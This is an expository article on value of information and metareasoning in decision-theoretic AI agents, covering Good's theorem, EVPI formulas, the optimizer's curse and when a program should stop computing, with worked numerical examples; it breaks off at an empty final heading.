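# Value of information and unknown options in decision-theoretic AI agents

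## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is roughly the average of how good its possible results are, weighted by how likely each one is. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted this rule as a design for machines. They give a program a list of actions, a way of scoring outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes, and the program picks the action with the highest expected score.

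A program built like this always has an answer, because any finite list of numbers has a highest one (or a tie for highest). This is true even if the agent has gathered little information, has overlooked the best thing it could do, or every option on its list is dreadful. A person in that position might wait, look something up or ask around. It is less obvious whether an agent that maximises expected utility can do the same, and what in its calculations would lead it to.

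### A dispute on LessWrong

The problem came up incidentally in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* was about whether natural selection could explain why people do things that bring them no future benefit. In the comments, a user called pjeby objected to the idea that people maximise utility. He thought they mostly act to keep the things they care about within tolerable limits. Another commenter answered that utility functions can model any agent whose behaviour is computable. Pjeby then asked whether someone could show him a utility function that models being uncertain.

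The first attempt assigned high utility to the facial expressions that go with indecision. But pjeby meant the things an uncertain person does, such as seeking more information, trying another way of ranking the choices, or wondering whether the problem has been framed correctly. He asked how a sorted list of utilities could represent any of that, and how the agent would find out that nothing on the list was acceptable. He added that choosing by utility presupposes knowing all the options, and he compared this assumption to the physicist's frictionless plane.

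In one reply, a commenter proposed keeping expected utility to rank the options and representing uncertainty by the standard deviation of the probability distribution for each option's utility. If two options have close expected utilities and a lot of uncertainty, it could be worth collecting more information before choosing, and an agent in that state can reasonably be called indecisive. pjeby replied that this requires a second system to manage the uncertainty of the first, and then presumably a third to manage the second. The commenter granted that such an agent would be no simpler than the alternatives, but maintained that a maximiser sometimes does best by putting off the decision and using resources to learn more.

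pjeby did not have a much better answer to the problem of unacceptable options himself. A defender of utility theory in the same thread, Perplexed, had asked him what a mind that works by tolerances does when no available choice is tolerable. He answered, "We waffle," or try to avoid deciding at all. This plausibly describes people in no-win situations, but it gives an engineer very little to implement.

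The participants never settled whether people are maximisers. Four of the questions they raised don't depend on it:

- Is the spread of an agent's utility estimates, meaning their standard deviation, the right signal that it should stop and learn more? The rival candidate is the value of information: how much better the agent expects to do by choosing after an observation than by choosing now. The two can disagree. If one option is worse than the other whatever the truth turns out to be, its utility can be as uncertain as anyone likes and learning more still won't improve the choice.
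- Does deciding whether to learn need a further decision system on top of the first, with another above that?
- What happens when the agent's list leaves out something it could have done?
- What should the agent do when nothing on the list is acceptable, and where does it get its standard of acceptability?

### Options, states and utilities

An option is something the agent can choose, and the option set is the options it actually compares. A state is a way the world might be, which the agent does not control and may not know. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and the utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it.

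The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates these terms with an umbrella. Someone who takes it will be dry but encumbered in any weather. Someone who leaves it at home will be wet if it rains, and dry with free hands if it doesn't. With a 40% chance of rain and some invented utilities, the problem looks like this:

| Option | It rains (probability 0.4) | It stays dry (probability 0.6) | Expected utility |
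|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 | 60 |

The last column comes from the usual formula,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome and P_A(o) is its probability if the agent chooses A. For leaving the umbrella at home that is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60. So the agent takes the umbrella, and the gap between its best and second-best option is 10.

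The LessWrong commenter wanted the agent to keep each option's standard deviation as well as its average. Taking the umbrella has a standard deviation of zero, since its utility is 70 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a standard deviation of about 49, because its utility is 60 points below the average in one state and 40 points above it in the other. The agent would therefore store two numbers for each option (70 and 0, 60 and 49), where pjeby's sorted list has one.

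Now suppose the agent can consult a perfectly reliable forecast before going out. If the forecast is for rain it takes the umbrella and gets 70. Otherwise it leaves the umbrella and gets 100. Before hearing the forecast it can expect 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 100 = 88, which is 18 more than the 70 it expects by choosing at once. The value of this information is 18, and the agent should consult the forecast if doing so costs less than that. (Most forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the general formula allows for it.)

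Someone else in the thread had proposed making a utility function produce indecision by adding a penalty for choices that later turn out to be mistakes. The table contains no such penalty, yet the agent still has a reason to wait. Carrying the umbrella on a dry day loses it 30 points, and it expects a dry day 60% of the time, so the expected loss is 18 points.

The table also helps with another of pjeby's complaints, that reducing preferences to a single ranking destroys information. In a way it does, since you can't tell from "70 beats 60" that leaving the umbrella is better in dry weather. But as a defender of utility theory pointed out to him, the information is lost only when the agent averages over the states in order to act. Until then the agent still has the table and can use it to work out whether a forecast is worth having.

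This seems right for uncertainty about the weather, but less clearly right for the kind of case pjeby had in mind, which came from his work on software that applies business rules. Suppose a shop has one rule that members get a discount and another that sale items carry none, and a member buys a sale item. Neither rule is a special case of the other. According to pjeby, the useful response is to recognize that somebody forgot to write down a rule, and a program that scores both rules and applies the higher-scoring one will never do that. Someone could add states to the table for what the shop's owner would want, and the uncertainty about the owner would then work like the uncertainty about rain, but they would have to think of adding those states.

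### A scale with no natural zero

The utilities in the table were invented, so we still need a way to get real ones. A ranking of outcomes is not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only rank the outcomes, the 5 could just as well be a 10, since the order stays the same. The averages are then 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better. For averages to be meaningful, the agent needs numbers that reflect the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

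Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to measure those distances with lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives them either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chances are adjusted until they don't care which option they get. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences.

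Such a scale records the relative size of the steps. The reference page *utility function* gives the example of an agent for which the step from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Adding 5 to all the agent's utilities, or doubling them all, would not change its behaviour. The scale's zero and unit are both arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

This affects whether an agent could tell that none of its options is acceptable. If we subtract 100 from every utility in the umbrella table, the expected utilities become −30 and −40, but the gap is still 10, the spread of leaving the umbrella is still 49, and the forecast is still worth 18. The agent's preferences are the same, though every option now has a negative expected utility, so the sign doesn't show how bad the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same ordering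 of the three cities fits a traveller for whom they range from living hell to a dream come true and another for whom they range from bad to quite bad.

pjeby had a stronger point here than he argued for. An agent can't tell from a list of expected utilities alone that every option on it is unacceptable. It also needs something to compare those utilities with, such as a threshold fixed beforehand on the same scale, or an option like doing nothing, with its own utility, that every other option has to beat.

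The standard deviation also depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. Doubling all the utilities in the table raises the spread of leaving the umbrella from 49 to 98. An agent told to gather information whenever an option's spread is above 50 would now consult the forecast when it would not have before, although its preferences haven't changed. A workable rule must use a comparison that doubling doesn't affect. The ratio of the gap to a spread stays the same because both double. Whether the value of information exceeds the cost of getting it also stays the same, provided the agent measures both in the same units of utility.

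### Actions that exist and actions the agent can evaluate

A reply under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* bluntly answers the charge that a maximiser assumes it knows all its options. On this account, the options are all the actions the agent could take at a given moment, and an action is mostly a list of voltages, one for every motor fibre in the body. The table of options contains every such list, so no action can be missing from it.

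pjeby objected that this ignores thinking, and that an "action" can be something like choosing a goal. The answer he got was to look at chess and Go programs. They typically assign utilities to moves on the board and not to their own processing, but a designer could assign utilities to mental tasks too, wherever that is useful.

The motor-fibre argument is hard to fault as a claim about what exists, and it also holds in practice for choosing a single move in chess. White has 20 legal first moves, and a program can list and score them all. Most agents have too many options for that. A modest robot with 20 motors and 10 settings for each has 10^20 joint settings to choose from at every instant, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years to score them all. If the robot changes its settings ten times in one second, there are 10^200 possible versions of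 that second of movement.

Even with enough speed, the agent can't score a row of the table without probabilities for what would follow from it, because utilities belong to outcomes. For example, a program that controls a keyboard might have to repair a fault it can't diagnose. One of its possible sequences of keystrokes is a letter to the one engineer who can. If its model of the world doesn't include her, it can't distinguish that letter from millions of letters to other strangers, so it has no sensible way to score that row even though the row is in the table.

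The motor-fibre table is also too coarse for the behaviour that started the argument. Sitting still for five minutes can involve the same voltages whether the agent is looking for a better plan or daydreaming. A designer can add separate rows for mental steps, as the chess reply suggests, but the value of looking for a better plan depends on what the search finds, so the agent would have to estimate that value before knowing the result.

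A related argument in the thread has the same weakness. According to this argument, any agent counts as a utility maximiser if one assigns utility 1 to whatever action it is going to take and utility 0 to all the others. This is true, but it doesn't help an agent that is still deciding, because whoever assigns the utilities must already know what the agent will do. One participant noticed this and asked whether such a function could supply the utility of a scenario or an expected utility, which is what a program would need from it.

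pjeby overshot in one respect. The axioms behind expected utility theory apply to some given set of options. One of them, Completeness, requires that the agent can compare any two members of the set, which is a different matter from the set containing everything the agent could do. An agent with a short list can satisfy all the axioms. The unwarranted step is to call its choice the best action available to it, when it is only the best on the list. The owner of the umbrella, for instance, might also have taken the bus, with a utility of 90, say, in any weather. Without that row in the table the agent takes the umbrella and gets 70, and even a perfect forecast would only have raised its expectation to 88.

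## Choosing between two known options

Suppose the agent knows it has exactly two options and can get either one for certain. It is unsure only how good each will be. This is the easiest setting in which to ask whether it should act or find out more.

### Why free information never hurts on average

The perfectly reliable forecast in the umbrella example was worth 18. A more realistic one might be right 80% of the time, whether or not rain is coming. It then predicts rain with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it predicts rain, the chance of rain is 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, so the agent takes the umbrella and gets 70. If it predicts dry weather, the chance of rain is 0.08/0.56, or about 14%, so the agent leaves the umbrella, with an expected utility of about 85.7. Before hearing the forecast, the agent can expect 0.44 × 70 + 0.56 × 85.7 = 78.8, which makes the forecast worth 8.8.

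A forecast that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because the agent would take the umbrella whatever the forecast. A prediction of dry weather lowers the chance of rain from 40% to about 31%, but the agent leaves the umbrella at home only when that chance is below 30%.

So the value can fall to zero. It can't go below zero, and the proof is short:

1. Let A be the option with the highest expected utility now.
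2. Take any observation e that the agent might make. Afterwards it chooses whichever option is best given e. That option is at least as good as A given e, because A is still available.
3. Weight both sides by the probability of each observation and add them up: Σ P(e) × max EU(X | e) ≥ Σ P(e) × EU(A | e), where the maximum runs over the options X.
4. The right-hand side equals EU(A), because the agent's probabilities after the observation, averaged over what it might observe, are the probabilities it has now.

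The left-hand side is the expected utility of looking first, and the difference between the two sides is the value of information. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that this value is positive exactly when there is some chance of an observation after which the agent's present choice is no longer the best one. In the umbrella case, any forecast that always leaves the chance of rain at 30% or more has zero value.

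Philosophers call the result Good's theorem, after a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, but he was not the first to prove it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey also proved it, in an unpublished note that later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Leonard Savage proved it again in 1954. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, then developed methods for applying this reasoning to business problems, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) brought it to engineers. Howard contrasted the value of information with Claude Shannon's measure of information, which depends only on probabilities, not on what is at stake.

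The proof needs several assumptions, most of which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out in detail:

- The observation is free. This covers time and missed opportunities as well as money, and it implies that no option disappears while the agent is looking.
- Observing does not itself change the states. Opening the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen can make it collapse, and the theorem says nothing about that kind of looking.
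- The agent updates by conditionalization, which means that its new probability for a state is its old probability for that state given what it has observed. It also has to know beforehand that it will do this.
- The possible observations form a partition, so that in each state exactly one of them is true and the agent learns that one. Ahmed and Salow describe someone glancing at an unmarked clock whose blurred impressions break this condition, so that looking makes their bets worse.
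- The agent maximises expected utility both before and after it looks.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to observations that shift the agent's probabilities without making anything certain. Other assumptions exclude agents that may well be rational, such as those that use a range of probabilities. Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The theorem holds for the agent in this example, which has one probability for each state and updates correctly.

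The theorem is about averages, so true information can still lead to a worse result. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14, 6 or 1 respectively. They would stay in, since going out has an expected utility of only 7. Then they ask whether it is raining and correctly learn that it is not. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so they go, find that it is windy and get 6, which is less than the 8 they would have got without asking. Asking was still the right decision, because beforehand they could expect 10 with probability 2/3 and 8 with probability 1/3, an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 if they didn't ask.

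A maximiser can decide whether to gather information the same way it makes any other choice, without the second decision system pjeby thought it would need. Ahmed and Salow treat "listen to the tip, then choose" as a third row in the table for a bet on a horse, with its own expected utility beside those of betting and not betting. The agent picks the row with the highest expected utility, as usual. This assumes that it can fill in the third row without effort, which is less plausible for a real program.

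### A formula for the normal case

The choice between two options, A and B, depends on the difference in their utilities, D = U(A) − U(B). Suppose the agent's beliefs about D follow a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation s. Then g is the gap between the two expected utilities, and it is zero or more because A is the option with the higher expected utility.

An agent that has to choose now takes A. If it could learn D exactly, it would still take A whenever D was positive, and it would switch to B whenever D was negative, which would gain it −D. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average of these gains, counting zero for the cases without a switch:

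EVPI = E[max(0, −D)].

To work this out, write D as g + sZ, where Z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then D is negative when Z is below −g/s, and the average is the integral of (−g − sz) φ(z) over all z below that point. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The −g part of the integral gives −g Φ(−g/s). The −sz part gives s φ(g/s), because the derivative of φ(z) is −z φ(z). So

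EVPI = s φ(g/s) − g Φ(−g/s).

The results for a gap of 2 are:

| Spread of the difference (s) | Chance that B is better | B's average advantage when it is better | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 34% | 3.3 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 42% | 7.3 | 3.07 |

The last column is the product of the previous two. When s is 1, the agent is rarely wrong about A and its mistakes are small, so checking is worth almost nothing. Raising s from 1 to 5 multiplies the value of checking by more than 130, because mistakes become both more common and larger. If running a conclusive test lowers the agent's payoff by 1, the agent should run it in the last two rows and skip it in the first.

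Real tests are seldom conclusive. If a test result is also normally distributed and has correlation r with D, the same formula gives the test's value once r × s replaces s. The value falls proportionally faster than the correlation. For a gap of 2 and a spread of 10, a test with a correlation of 0.5 is worth 1.15, as in the middle row, and one with a correlation of 0.1 is worth 0.008.

### Gap against spread

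The formula supports the LessWrong commenter's idea that information is worth more when two expected utilities are close. But the commenter gave each option its own standard deviation, while the s in the formula is the standard deviation of the difference between the two options.

Suppose a driver is choosing between two routes home, and utility is measured in minutes saved. Each route's travel time has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and route A is 2 minutes faster on average. If both routes cross the same bridge, and all the uncertainty comes from the traffic on it, then A is 2 minutes faster every day. A traffic report would help the driver predict when they will get home, but it could not change which route they choose. If the routes cross different bridges with unrelated traffic, a perfect report is worth about 4.7 minutes.

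The general rule for two options with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B is

s² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between the two utilities. With both standard deviations at 10 and a gap of 2, the values are:

| Correlation between the options | Spread of the difference | EVPI |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | 7.02 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 4.70 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.07 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

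An agent that stores only a mean and a standard deviation for each option holds the same four numbers in all five rows, so it can't tell a report worth 7 minutes from a worthless one. It must also store the correlation or go back to the full table of states, which contains it. Storing correlations adds one number for two options and 45 for ten, because each pair of options has its own.

Even the spread of the difference can mislead if the gap is ignored. In the umbrella example, raising the chance of rain from 30% to 50% increases the spread of the difference from about 46 to 50 but reduces the value of a perfect forecast from 21 to 15. At 30% the two options are tied, whereas at 50% taking the umbrella is ahead by 20, so the forecast is less likely to overturn the choice. De Lara and Gossner prove more generally that information influences actions most, and is worth most, when it breaks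 a tie between options.

The ratio g/s combines the two quantities and indicates how uncertain the choice is, but the agent can't use it alone to decide whether information is worth the resources needed to get it. A gap of 0.02 with a spread of 0.1 has the same ratio as a gap of 2 with a spread of 10, but on the same scale perfect information is worth 0.03 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

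### Never more than half a standard deviation

The normal formula requires a normal distribution, and an agent may not know the shape of its uncertainty. Even then, the agent should never pay more than half a standard deviation of the difference between two options to learn which is better, whether or not the distribution is symmetric. A commenter on LessWrong once suggested this limit as a rule of thumb for symmetric distributions, with a limit of one standard deviation for the rest.

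The loss from wrongly taking A is max(0, −D). This is never more than the amount by which D falls short of its own mean, max(0, g − D), since g is zero or more. For any distribution, the shortfalls below the mean and the excesses above it balance out, so the average shortfall is half of the average absolute deviation from the mean. And the average absolute deviation is never more than the standard deviation. Putting these together,

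EVPI ≤ s/2.

The limit can't be tightened without taking the gap into account. If D is equally likely to be +s or −s, the options are tied in expectation. The agent then chooses wrongly half the time and loses s with each mistake, so perfect information is worth exactly s/2. If D is normally distributed with no gap, perfect information is worth about 0.4s. This falls to 0.083s when the gap is one standard deviation and 0.0085s when it is two.

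Someone objected to the rule of thumb with the case of a difference that is certain to lie between 10 and 20, with every value in between equally likely. The standard deviation is about 2.9, yet information is worth nothing because the agent already knows which option is better. The commenter replied, fairly, that the rule gives a ceiling and not a price. Still, an agent that knows its gap can have a lower ceiling. The loss max(0, −D) equals (|D| − D)/2, and the average of |D| is never more than √(g² + s²), so

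EVPI ≤ (√(g² + s²) − g)/2.

For the objector's case this gives about 0.14, where half the standard deviation gives 1.4. In the umbrella problem, with a gap of 10 and a spread of 49, it gives 20 and the simpler limit gives 24.5. The true value is 18. (The normal formula would give about 15, because two kinds of weather don't make a bell curve.)

These limits are useful mainly for deciding not to seek more information. The driver with two separate bridges can tell that no report is worth more than about 7 minutes, even without knowing anything about the shape of the traffic distribution.

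### A loss that all options share

Section 1's example of subtracting 100 from every utility left the value of the forecast at 18. That was no accident of the numbers. If every outcome gets worse by an amount c, the expected utility of each option falls by c, both now and after any observation. The best option stays the best, and its expected utility is c lower. So the value of deciding after the observation is c lower and the value of deciding now is c lower, and when the agent subtracts one from the other, c cancels:

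Suppose an agent chooses between two known options, X ranges over those options, and the agent loses utility c whether or not it uses evidence e to choose. The expected gain from using the evidence is [Σ P(e) × max EU(X | e) − c] − [max EU(X) − c] = Σ P(e) × max EU(X | e) − max EU(X). The gain doesn't depend on c because c is subtracted in both cases.

This result does not depend on normal distributions or on having only two options. The loss can also be uncertain, as long as it is the same for every option in each state. Suppose a storm might delay the driver by five hours on either route. This possibility lowers both expected utilities and increases both standard deviations, but it does not change D. A storm warning therefore has no value for choosing a route unless it also provides information about how the routes compare.

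The value of information therefore doesn't address pjeby's question of how an agent would find out that nothing on its list is acceptable. Consider an agent whose two options have expected utilities of −1000 and −1002, with a spread of 1 for the difference. Perfect information would raise its expected utility by only 0.008, so it acts immediately unless gathering the information would lower its utility by less than that. An agent with options at 1002 and 1000 and the same spread also acts immediately, for the same reason. Both agents are right if the list is fixed, since neither can gain much by choosing more carefully between its two options.

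A storm warning could be worth a great deal if the driver could also stay at the office overnight, because staying would avoid the loss that the other options share. But the calculation can include that option only if it is already on the list.

### Why the best estimate is usually too high

So far, we have treated the agent's expected utilities as correct averages over its uncertainty. In practice, they often come from a limited study or a rough simulation, and they contain errors. Errors that are harmless for each option alone can cause problems when the agent picks the option with the highest estimate.

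Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased (its errors average zero). If two options are both truly worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate is 0.56 on average. With three such options the highest estimate averages 0.85, and with thirty it averages around 2, according to a textbook passage by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The agent always gets 0, so it falls short by the full estimate. The average shortfall grows with the number of options because each one adds another chance of a large overestimate.

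The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate then tends to be the best one. It weakens more slowly than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the original paper's figures for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper. When they are three standard deviations apart, the agent picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

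The optimizer's curse and Good's theorem both rest on the fact that, for any set of uncertain numbers, the average of their maximum is at least as large as the maximum of their averages. In Good's theorem, the numbers are the agent's expected utilities after an observation, and the excess is a real gain from choosing better. In the optimizer's curse, they are noisy estimates, and some or all of the excess is noise that the agent has selected. An agent that mistakes this noise for a real gain will overestimate the value of its choice.

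The curse can also lead the agent to pick the wrong option when some estimates are more reliable than others. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. This is right when all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent had no reason beforehand to prefer any option.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before seeing the estimate. Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A rough study values project A at 70, with a standard error of 20, and a careful study values project B at 60, with a standard error of 5. If the distributions are normal, the agent should start at 50 and move a fraction 10²/(10² + standard error²) of the way to each estimate, which is 20%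 for A and 80% for B. The adjusted values are 54 for A and 58 for B, so B is now 4 higher, whereas A was 10 higher before the adjustment.

The adjustment also changes the value of further study. If the errors in the two studies are independent, the remaining uncertainty about the difference has a standard deviation of 10, and with a gap of 4 the formula gives an EVPI of 2.3. An agent that took the estimates at face value, and treated the studies' errors as its only uncertainty, would get 4.2. Taking estimates at face value can also understate the value of further study, leaving the agent too confident in the leading option to check it. For two equally reliable estimates that are 3 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 for both the prior and the errors, the face-value EVPI is 0.009 and the adjusted one is 0.029.

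The remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* works if the prior is right. Each adjusted value is then the average true value given everything the studies found, so choosing the highest creates no further bias. Some readers doubted that the remedy achieves much, since the adjusted values are still estimates. The prior is the weak point, because an error in it carries over into the adjusted values. One reader suggested estimating the prior from the whole batch of options, as statisticians do with hierarchical models. This seems sensible for someone comparing thirty similar projects, but an agent with only two options has very little data for estimating the prior.

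## A program deciding how long to compute

An agent can learn something new about the world from forecasts and tests. A program can also improve its estimates without new data, by calculating. The rules of chess and the position on the board already determine which move is best, but a program would have to search an enormous number of continuations to find it. Until then, it has only estimates of how good each move is, and further search will change them.

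Expected utility theory normally assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, and such an agent would have no reason to calculate. A real program can't predict the result of a step of calculation, so the step is like an observation. The value-of-information theorem therefore applies, except that this observation always takes time. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing calculations by how much they were expected to improve the decision. Good wanted to use this to control search in chess.

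### Compute while it pays

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general rule in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises it. The program always has a current best action, α. Performing a computation S might change its mind, and α_S is the action it would prefer afterwards. The value of computation is

VOC(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|),

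where |S| is how long the computation takes and TC is the cost of that much time. The program performs the computation with the highest value, updates its estimates and repeats. When no computation has a positive value, it does α.

The formula assumes that delay is equally harmful whichever action the program ends up taking. This is often false in medicine, where delay harms a patient who needs treatment but may not matter to one who doesn't. Eric Horvitz, working on such cases at Stanford in the late 1980s, arrived at much the same rule. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she may have a cardiac arrest without a ventilator, but an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The right choice depends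 on whether the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold, and a program has to calculate that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables.

Their algorithm splits the calculation into 144 smaller problems. Each took about 12 seconds on a computer of the time, so solving them all would take 29 minutes. But the algorithm also gives upper and lower bounds on the final probability as it runs, and the distance between them halved roughly every 36 seconds. Suppose the threshold is 30% and after 72 seconds the bounds are 40% and 65%. The program should recommend the ventilator at once, because no further calculation can bring the probability below 30%. In sample runs, Horvitz and his colleagues found that the bounds could settle the decision well before the calculation was finished.

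### Where looking one step ahead fails

To use the rule exactly, a program would have to know what it will compute later, since the benefit of one computation may depend on the next. Russell and Wefald approximated the rule by valuing each computation as if it were the last one before acting, which is called the myopic rule.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and the current estimate for option B is 8. Two tests of B are available, and each moves the estimate up or down by 1.5 with equal chance. One test can raise the estimate to at most 9.5, so one test alone cannot change the choice. If each test lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, the first test has a net value of −0.05 under the myopic rule, and the agent takes A without testing.

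An agent that looks two steps ahead can work backwards:

1. If the first test is favourable, B stands at 9.5. A second test then brings it to 11 or back to 8. The agent switches to B in the first case and gains 1, so the second test is worth 0.5, or 0.45 after its cost.
2. If the first test is unfavourable, B stands at 6.5 and can't get above 8. The agent stops and takes A.
3. The first test therefore gives an even chance of reaching a position worth 0.45 more. Its value is 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.175.

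The agent has a one-in-four chance of gaining 1, which is worth 0.25, and it runs 1.5 tests on average, which subtracts 0.075. The myopic rule would run the second test if the first had succeeded, but it never runs the first.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the myopic rule would compute, the best possible policy would compute too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also show that stopping is right if an agent following the rule would stop now and in every position it could reach by computing further. The example fails this condition because the agent would compute further in the position where B stands at 9.5.

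*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that a program can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the value available if it chooses computations by information gain instead of the value of computation. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which option is best. For example, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth either 9.999 or 10.001 with equal chance, and C is worth 110 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. Checking B yields about one bit of information but raises the expected value of the choice by only 0.0005. Checking C yields about 0.08 bits, because C is almost certainly worth 0, but raises the expected value of the choice by 1.

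### Computation as a sequence of decisions

In a paper that first appeared in 2012, Hay and colleagues modelled the whole problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model for sequences of choices. The state is the list of results the program has computed so far. In each state, the program can run another computation, which gives a reward of −c and adds a result to the list, or it can stop, which gives a reward equal to the expected utility of whichever option now looks best. If the problem is small enough, working backwards from the end, as in the example, gives the best policy.

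In this formulation, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the expected value of perfect information divided by the utility deducted for each computation. If the two tests of B reveal its value completely, perfect information is worth 0.25, so the limit is five tests, compared with the 1.5 that the policy above uses on average.

The limit holds only on average. Suppose an agent can choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. It can simulate the second option to learn which rate is correct. Its beliefs depend only on the difference between the numbers of simulated successes and failures, so after one of each it has the same beliefs as when it started. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile. An unlucky agent can keep returning to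 this point and compute for longer than the decision was worth, without making a mistake at any step.

In another example from the same paper, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Checking either one costs 0.2. The agent already knows the value of a third option. If that value is −2, the agent should check option 1 first, because option 2 would still be the best choice even if checking it gave a bad result. If the value is 1, the agent should check option 2 first, because it can switch to the third option if the result is bad. The two uncertain options are the same in both cases, so an agent that scored each one on its own average and spread, and checked the one with the highest score first, would be wrong in one case.

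Solving the process exactly is usually infeasible. Tuisov notes that it is generally as hard as the search problem that the computations were meant to solve. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that looks as many steps ahead as necessary but considers computations about only one option at a time. It handles the A and B example correctly because both tests concern B. In simulations with 25 options, it did clearly better than the myopic rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

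They also tried a related method in Go, on a 9×9 board. It estimated the value of simulating each possible move, stopped when that value fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. The right threshold depends on how much a saved simulation would help a later move, which the program can't easily know, so the researchers found a workable threshold by trial. With 10,000 simulations per move, the method won 64% of games against a standard method.

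### Learning when to stop

In 2018, Callaway, Gul and colleagues proposed in *Learning to select computations* that a program learn the value of computation from practice. The benefit of further computation is at least the benefit of a single step (the myopic estimate) and at most the benefit of perfect information. The program estimates the value as a weighted average of these two bounds and the value of perfect information about only what the computation concerns. It then subtracts the cost of a step multiplied by another weight, which accounts for the steps that may follow. It finds the weights by trying different ones on many practice problems and keeping those that score best.

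In the A and B example, the myopic estimate is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.25. If the program puts all the weight on perfect information and uses a cost weight of 1.5, it values the first test at 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, which is the test's exact value. A program that learned weights close to these would run the test.

Callaway and colleagues compared their method with others on choices between two and five options, each with an unknown chance of success. The score is the expected reward of the chosen option minus the cost of computing, averaged over a range of costs:

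| Rule for choosing computations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 |
| General-purpose deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 |
| Always compute as much as allowed | 0.20 |

The blinkered policy was slightly better here, but it takes more work to compute and doesn't apply directly to planning a series of actions. On planning problems, the learned rule scored 0.392 per action, compared with 0.368 for an adapted blinkered policy and 0.307 for the myopic rule. These are small artificial problems. The method also assumes that the program has an exact model of what its own computations do, and calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

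### The regress

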